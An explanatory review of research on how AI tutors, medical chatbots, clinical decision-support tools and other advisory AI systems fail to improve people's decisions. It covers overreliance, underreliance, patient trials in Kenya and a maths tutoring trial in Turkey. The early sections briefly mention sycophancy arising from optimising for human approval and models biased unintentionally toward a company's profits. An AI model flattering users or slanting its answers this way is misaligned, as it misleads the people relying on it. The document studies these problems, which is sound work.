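# How AI tools meant to improve understanding and decisions fail

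## What these tools are for and how their failure is measured

People use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to learn subjects, check facts, get advice, settle disagreements and predict events. Most of these tools run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. According to a usage report cited in *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, practical guidance, writing and seeking information make up nearly 78% of global use.

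An AI tutor explains a subject and sets exercises. An adviser suggests what to do about a symptom, a quarrel or a struggling business. An answer engine gives a written reply instead of a search engine's list of links. A fact-checker judges whether a claim is true, a mediator helps a group discuss an issue and reach a decision, and a forecaster puts a probability on a future event. A person reads the output of each of these tools and then decides what to believe or do. AI agents instead carry out tasks themselves, such as changing a company's code, so they can fail without a person making a judgement in between.

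AI built to deceive, such as automated propaganda, is also a separate matter. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes between tools that help people find out what is true, AI that confuses people unintentionally, and deliberate manipulation. It treats the last two as ends of a spectrum. For example, a company might train a model with something like its own profits as the signal and bias the answers without meaning to.

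A tool meant to help can mislead its user, worsen public debate (for instance, by filling it with plausible but wrong material), or concentrate influence in a few hands. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a loop that leads to the last of these, in which whoever has the best tools turns better information into money or political power, and so stays ahead. Experiments mostly measure whether a tool misleads its user, because researchers can count one person's mistakes much more easily than they can assess the quality of public debate.

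### Ground truth and proxies

To show that a tool misled somebody, a researcher needs a ground truth, which is an independent record of the right answer to score the output against. Exam questions have one, and forecasts get one when the outcome is known. A lot of advice has none, because nobody can look up whether a person should have left their job. Forethought cites conceptual research as an especially hard case, since people are poor at telling a clarifying explanation from a merely satisfying one.

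Without a ground truth, developers and researchers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as a helpfulness rating in place of accuracy. A proxy tends to become a worse measure of its target when someone optimises hard for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example from chatbot training, where optimising too hard for human approval can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

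*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether explanations could help people judge if a text was written by a person or an AI. With only the text, participants were right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers then trained a model to write more helpful explanations, using a simulated reader to score them. The explanations raised people's accuracy to 63.8% when the simulated reader was built from human decisions, but only to 55.2% when it was built from an LLM's decisions. Even with the model's explanations from before this training, the LLM was right 76.4% of the time while people stayed near chance, so it was a poor substitute for human readers.

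### Person, tool and pair

A tool's accuracy does not show whether it helps, even when measured against perfect ground truth. The user may already know the answer, may ignore the tool, or may trust it when it is wrong. A proper test therefore scores the user alone, the tool alone, and the two together on the same questions.

Suppose a person alone gets 70 of 100 decisions right and the tool alone gets 85. When the person sees the tool's answers and makes the final decisions, they correct 5 of its 15 errors but wrongly override 20 of its correct answers.

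| | Person follows the tool | Person overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (85 decisions) | 65 right | 20 wrong |
| Tool wrong (15 decisions) | 10 wrong | 5 right |

The pair scores 65 + 5 = 70. The tool has added nothing, though its 85% would look impressive if reported alone. The person would have done better by copying all the tool's answers.

The 10 decisions in the bottom left are cases of overreliance, accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. The 20 in the top right are cases of underreliance, rejecting its output when it is right. Both terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the tool. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish overreliance from trust in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, since people also rely on a tool to save time or effort. Overreliance often stems from automation bias, the tendency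 to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence or judgement. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people dismiss good advice from a machine, sometimes because they have seen it make a mistake.

The arithmetic generalises. Let $p$ be the tool's accuracy, $a$ the share of its correct answers that the person accepts, and $r$ the share of its wrong answers that the person puts right. Then

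$$\text{pair accuracy} = pa + (1-p)r,$$

and the pair beats the tool only if $(1-p)r > p(1-a)$. With a tool that is right 85% of the time, each percentage point of correct answers that the person rejects has to be paid for with 5.7 points of corrected errors. At 95% the price is 19 points. So the better the tool gets, the harder it is for a person to improve on it, and the more each mistaken override costs.

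People using these tools need a sense of which answers to doubt. A tool can give them this if its stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the tool is right. A calibrated forecaster who says "80%", for example, is right in about eight of ten such cases. Users who know the limits of their own knowledge can make use of a tool's calibrated confidence.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that most now ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Without that first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether someone followed correct advice or already agreed with it. Trust questionnaires cannot replace this step, since a user may have great trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, which limits what we can conclude about professionals. A score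 from a single session also does not measure skill loss, a decline in what a person can do unaided.

A chatbot's answers depend on who is using it, but the table above also assumes that a tool gives every user the same answer. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) collected all three scores on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, using two models that are now old, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The gap between the models was 25 percentage points when they answered alone and 5 to 9 points when people used them.

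Part of the reason was how people asked their questions. The researchers studied over 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer, even though GPT-4o had answered the same question correctly in all 50 attempts when given the full text. The model had given the user the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related but different question or left out a necessary detail. The chatbot was still useful on balance. Among people who had first answered on their own, it helped correct 54% of wrong answers and led people to change 10% of right answers to wrong ones.

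### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard reference on whether human-AI pairs beat their members, but it predates most research on chatbots. It covers 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the pair. These experiments gave 370 measured effects, each expressed as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation.

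Human-AI pairs did much better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with that same baseline, pairs did worse on decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options ($g = -0.27$). They did better on average at creating content ($g = 0.19$), but that estimate came from only 34 effects and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

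It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. Where the person alone beat the AI, the pair beat both ($g = 0.46$). Where the AI alone beat the person, the pair fell short of the AI ($g = -0.54$). The review cites a neat illustration from a team that used the same set-up on three tasks, with an equally accurate AI each time, and gives the scores for two of them:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
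|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. This hypothesis fits the formula, because someone who knows birds would have a high $r$ and lose little on $a$.

It was unclear how far these averages applied to newer tools. The effects varied enormously between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the 2022–23 studies alone showed no overall effect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI only in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract 1,955 effects from 420 of them. Pairs again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of the two working alone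 ($g = -0.35$).

The second figure rests on 171 effects, because fewer than one in ten comparisons included a score for the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Some evidence also suggests that small experiments exaggerate the gain over people alone. People checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, whereas the 2024 review found that they made no difference. These last two findings are correlations across very different experiments, so they are better treated as ideas to test than as design rules.

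People who consult an AI model can become more accurate and still do worse than the model would alone. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or experience. The participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but five of the eight models scored over 80% on their own.

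Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only about 3% of cases. Underreliance was the larger problem. When participants started out wrong and the model was right, they switched to the correct answer just 36.4% of the time. Some of the harmful switches came from the wording and emphasis of the analysis. One participant gave up a correct answer about a patient with earwax and good hearing after the analysis mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss.

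A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone, even when the task is a decision. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional optimisation algorithm proposed how much stock to order, an LLM revised the proposal and a person made the final call. This chain did about 10% better than the stronger of two shorter chains, one pairing the algorithm with a person and the other pairing it with an LLM. The natural comparison is simpler for an AI mediator, which steers the discussion and leaves the choice to the group. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that 56.5% of groups with an LLM facilitator picked the correct candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without one.

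### Matching the help to the task

If people cannot tell a tool's good answers from its bad ones, showing them its reasons or its confidence might help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both in three studies with university students, and the results differed by task.

In the first study, 27 participants solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

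In the second study, 100 students in five groups solved similar puzzles, which the researchers had picked so that the AI was right on 60% of them. Students without AI solved 24.6% correctly. The four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between those shown the answer alone, a written explanation, a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for each option.

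The third study used verbal logic problems from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with 80 new students and an AI that was again right six times in ten. Here, explanations made a large difference.

| What students saw | Correct AI answers accepted | AI errors put right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
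| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group with LLM explanations scored higher than the AI's 60%, and even these students missed more than half of its errors. The study had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much any of the help improved on what students could do alone.

The contrast may arise because readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal problem line by line, but have to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture first. The cause remains uncertain because the studies used different models as well as different tasks, and each group had only 20 students.

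Cohen and colleagues also calculated, after the fact, how the puzzle-solvers who saw probabilities would have scored if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top option was well ahead of the second, and the student's answer otherwise. The score would have been 69.5%, higher than that of any actual group. But this rule depends on the AI being well calibrated, and on the law school questions the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

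## Medical advice for patients and doctors

One in six American adults asks a chatbot about their health at least once a month, according to a survey cited by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). Their study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether the answers help.

The researchers, many of them at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The test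 therefore had a ground truth, but it was based on doctors' opinions of invented cases.

Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

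| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of these chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

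The measure of how well people identified conditions is less reliable than the measure of how well they chose an action. An answer counted as correct if it included any one condition from the doctors' list, so longer answers had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. This may explain some of the large gap between models and people. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, and the gap is much smaller there, since the models alone averaged 56.3%.

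### What gets lost between user and model

Bean and colleagues also checked which conditions came up in the conversations, which shows roughly where information was lost. Given the full text of a case, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When a person described the case, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, and the person's final answer included one in fewer than 35%.

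The first drop occurred partly because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to the model's questions, and the other nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

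Omitting one detail could change the advice. Two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. That person got advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, because patients can't be expected to know which details matter.

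The models also made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. Two others focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation, although the study was set in Britain.

The second drop happened after the chatbot replied. It mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant accepted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better, including one who withheld some information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it and another who redirected the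 conversation after the model misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

In the study reported in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), users left a relevant condition out of their final answer in about half of the conversations where one came up. A more accurate model would not necessarily have changed that. Oxford attributes the risk to the chatbots' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information", but this explains only part of the result.

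Bean and colleagues tried two ways to find these failures without recruiting over a thousand people. The first test used 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly got passing scores. But in several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. In the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people, and they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

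Researchers often use simulated patients, so this affects how to read later work. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a 2026 simulation with six models, found that ordinary conversation changed diagnostic accuracy by at most 6 percentage points compared with a single full question. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that real conversations would reduce accuracy more. Accuracy in the simulation also fell markedly when the patient kept pushing a favourite explanation. This finding seems more likely to apply to real patients, because they often have a theory about what is wrong with them.

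### Doctors who get wrong advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 in which some physicians could use GPT-4 alongside the usual references. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. This early result was disappointing because doctors know which symptoms to report and have the training to judge the reply, so one might expect both losses to be smaller for them.

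The opposite danger is that doctors follow a model's wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) measured this in 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

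Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The effect on first-choice diagnosis was larger, at 18.3 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial compared bad advice from ChatGPT with good advice. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether doctors would do better with no advice. Clinics would also soon stop using a tool that was badly wrong in half of all cases. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, scores dropped by about 28 points on each. At that rate, a tool that was wrong one time in ten would lower doctors' overall scores by about 3 points, which its correct answers could easily offset.

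That estimate assumes that doctors stay equally alert when errors are rare, and they may not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

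Warnings can reduce the damage from wrong AI recommendations. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training used recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors inserted into three of six cases. Some also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation, averaged from three other LLMs' judgements. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

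I would expect such a warning to work less well in practice.

 An error that researchers have planted is probably easy for other models to spot, whereas models may well share the mistakes they make naturally.

There is also evidence that doctors in ordinary practice don't simply adopt what a chatbot gives them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could do little better than chance at telling from the doctors' notes which patients had used it. This rules out wholesale copying, but the same result would be expected if the doctors had ignored the chatbot's reports.

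### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

In all of these trials, the doctor sees the AI's opinion while still forming their own. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult instead checks what the clinician has already written and interrupts only if something looks wrong. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Penda and OpenAI, describes the tool and its first large test.

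When a clinician completes a key part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on, but they can still reject the advice.

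Penda arrived at this design through trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They clicked it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda also tried checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. When the threshold for red was too low, there were so many alerts that clinicians were likely to start ignoring them.

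From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666. These are the results from March onwards, after a month for getting used to the system:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
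|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

Judging from the figures, in visits without the tool, the raters found a diagnostic error about a third of the time and a treatment error more than half the time, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

Results were much weaker in the first month, when treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as their colleagues, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't show. Penda then sped up the system, coached clinicians, and told each of them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among their colleagues. The model was the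 same throughout, so the improvement came from the software around it and from persuading people to use it.

Clinicians also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but did not fall among those without it. Those with the tool may have been learning from the alerts. A study of doctors who perform colonoscopies gives some reason to doubt that the improvement would last without AI Consult.

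The error figures call for caution. The raters judged notes and never saw patients, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly about whether a visit contained an error. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, the reduction in treatment errors rose from 12.7% to 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the increase, since an LLM had also guided the notes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

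Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to go elsewhere for help (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

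Penda's safety reports included two deaths that AI Consult might have helped prevent. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels, for whom the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. This happened early on, when the alerts did not always display properly, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

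### A trial that measured patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that tested whether patients benefit. The trial ran from April to July 2025 at 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, and still used GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged.

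Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

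Although patients' health did not measurably improve, the clinicians' notes were better, as in the earlier study. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the clinician had the tool.

One reason is that few treatments failed in either group, which left little to improve and made a small benefit hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Another reason is that better plans did not always lead to different treatment. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to patients with a fever about as often with the tool as without it.

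Clinicians also passed up a lot of good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision on whether to follow it justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to encourage use. The clinicians' behavior was much closer to underreliance than to the automation bias that Qazi and colleagues found. The difference may have to do with how the advice arrives, since it is easier to accept a ready-made diagnosis than to reverse one's own in the middle of a busy clinic.

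### MAI-DxO, an AI tested without users

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer systems do far better on difficult diagnoses. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its MAI-DxO system in *Science*. The system uses several AI agents as a panel of doctors, who question a simulated patient, order tests, and debate diagnoses before settling on one. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

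An earlier version, from 2025, scored 85.5% against 20% for physicians. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that those physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues. The new study partly answers this objection. In *의사보다 낫네*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports that physicians scored 22% without references, so textbooks and internet searches added 14 points and still left them 47 points behind. But in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) points out that the comparison did not include specialists, who would normally handle such cases. The site also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best, and that Microsoft's panel arrangement added to it.

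Another *Science* paper, from April 2026, used real patients' records. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model on cases that included past emergency department visits. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus explained their symptoms.

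These results leave little doubt that AI can diagnose well from good information. They cannot show how well it would do with the information patients actually give, because simulated patients describe symptoms such as headaches without difficulty, and hospital records contain what a doctor has already thought worth asking and writing down. The results also don't show how doctors would respond to the AI's diagnosis or whether patients would end up healthier. Published puzzle cases are little help in estimating how often a system would order needless tests for people with nothing much wrong. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, which could answer some of these questions.

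### Whether people are now the weak link

If an AI is right 83% of the time and a doctor 36%, one could argue that the doctor should stop interfering. The formula for pair accuracy supports this argument. Suppose a doctor could correct 36% of the AI's errors, the same as their overall score on these cases. This is generous, because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average. The doctor would still have to accept about 93% of the AI's correct answers to avoid doing worse than the AI alone. In the studies so far, people have accepted a much smaller share. For example, the medically trained participants in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues usually failed to switch to the model's correct answer when they had started out wrong.

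Automation bias also supports the argument, although people usually cite it as a reason for caution. A doctor's review is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. If doctors reject good advice and accept bad advice, the review adds little safety and makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

Even if doctors should override AI less often, it still depends on them, or on someone else, to examine the patient and report what they find. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, a sign that an infant might have a heart defect. She credited AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis, but the tool could not have listened to the infant's heart. In three of the safety reports at Penda, the tool could not have helped because the clinician never entered the necessary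 details or the patient left too early.

A convincing trial would separate these two jobs by having clinicians examine every patient, then randomly assigning each patient to one of three groups. The clinician would choose the treatment alone, choose it after seeing the AI's advice, or have to follow the AI. If patients in the last group did best, letting clinicians overrule the AI would be harming them. The trial would have to be large, because an AI that does better on average could still make rare mistakes that a doctor would have caught. The Kenyan trial was too small to detect rare harms. None of the trials above had a group in which the AI's decision was final, so the evidence for removing the clinician's veto comes from written cases.

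When someone asks a chatbot for medical advice at home, no doctor is involved, and the patient has to describe the problem and decide what to do, however good the model is. Bean and colleagues, who collected their data in autumn 2024, expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. A system that asks the right questions, as MAI-DxO does with simulated patients, could recover much of what users leave out, and users would be less likely to miss one clear recommendation than the right answer in a list of possibilities. But most of the gap between the two models that Chang and colleagues tested disappeared once people were using them.

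The age of the model matters less for automation bias. Qazi and colleagues deliberately put errors in the advice to measure how doctors respond to them, and a better model mainly changes how often doctors encounter errors. With experience, doctors may also come to trust a reliable tool too much, or tire of its alerts. Few researchers have studied these changes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the tool.

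## AI tutors and what remains when the tool is removed

An AI tutor is meant to help students solve later problems alone. The teacher usually knows the answer to an exercise already, so getting it right with the AI's help matters less than getting a diagnosis right when a doctor consults an AI. Researchers testing a tutor therefore have to remove it before they measure what students can do.

### A maths trial in Turkey

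*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. Four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic on the board, students practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

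The researchers formed three groups from whole classes, and only the practice period differed between them. The control group had textbooks and notes. The other two groups also had laptops with a chat window running on GPT-4. One group used a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, which had the text of the problem and instructions to tutor the student and follow the student's requests. The other used a guarded tutor, which also had a correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. Its instructions were to ask for the student's own work first, start with as little help as possible, and never give the full solution.

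These are the average scores, found by adding each version's estimated effect to the control group's average:

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The guarded tutor's safeguards prevented this harm. It more than doubled practice scores, but its students' exam scores were not detectably different from those of students who used a textbook.

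The evidence suggests that the plain chatbot did harm because students copied its answers, rather than because its mistakes confused them. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. If its faulty reasoning had confused students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems matching the ones it got wrong, but they did not. Students also lost about as many practice marks to the chatbot's arithmetic slips as to its errors of logic, although high school students should find arithmetic slips easier to spot. In the chat records, students mostly asked the plain chatbot for the answer, while users of the guarded tutor increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts.

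The guarded tutor differed from the plain chatbot both in having the right answers and in withholding them. The error analysis suggests that withholding them mattered more. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, which would raise practice scores further and make copying more tempting.

### Why practice misled the students

Students in both groups misjudged how they had done. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better in it.

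Students who have only a textbook find out what they do not understand when they get stuck. A chatbot gets them past the difficulty, and a finished page of problems then looks like progress even if the chatbot did the work. Practice scores could mislead teachers in the same way. A school that judged the plain chatbot by those scores would have called it a success. Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

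### Tutors that raised exam scores

Other trials have found that AI can improve how well students do unaided. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students in classes with AI tools designed by their instructors learned 0.32 standard deviations more than students in classes without the tools (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. Most of the scores came from supervised paper exams, where students could not have copied from a chatbot.

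*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of a platform called Medly, found a similar effect in pupils revising for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils averaged 13.95 marks with Medly and 11.39 with ordinary revision ($g = 0.33$). However, 30.7% of the 929 pupils who took the first test did not take the last one. The control group lost more of its pupils than the Medly group did, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

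*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and Eedi, an online maths platform, in which 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools had maths tutoring by chat. Some pupils received messages drafted by a model that Google had trained for teaching. An expert tutor revised each draft until they would have been happy to send it themselves. These pupils went on to solve 66.2% of new problems on later topics, while pupils who had human tutors alone solved 60.7%. The trial was small and did not test how pupils would do if nobody checked the messages.

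Involving teachers in the design cannot fully explain these gains, because teachers also wrote the material for the guarded tutor in Turkey. The size of a gain also depends on what the control group did. The Turkish control group practised on the same problems, straight after a lesson on the topic, so it was probably a tougher comparison than pupils left to revise as usual.

Even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on later tests, and the gain was still there a week later. Contractor and Reyes describe the AI as an off-the-shelf product and report that students took the tests without it.

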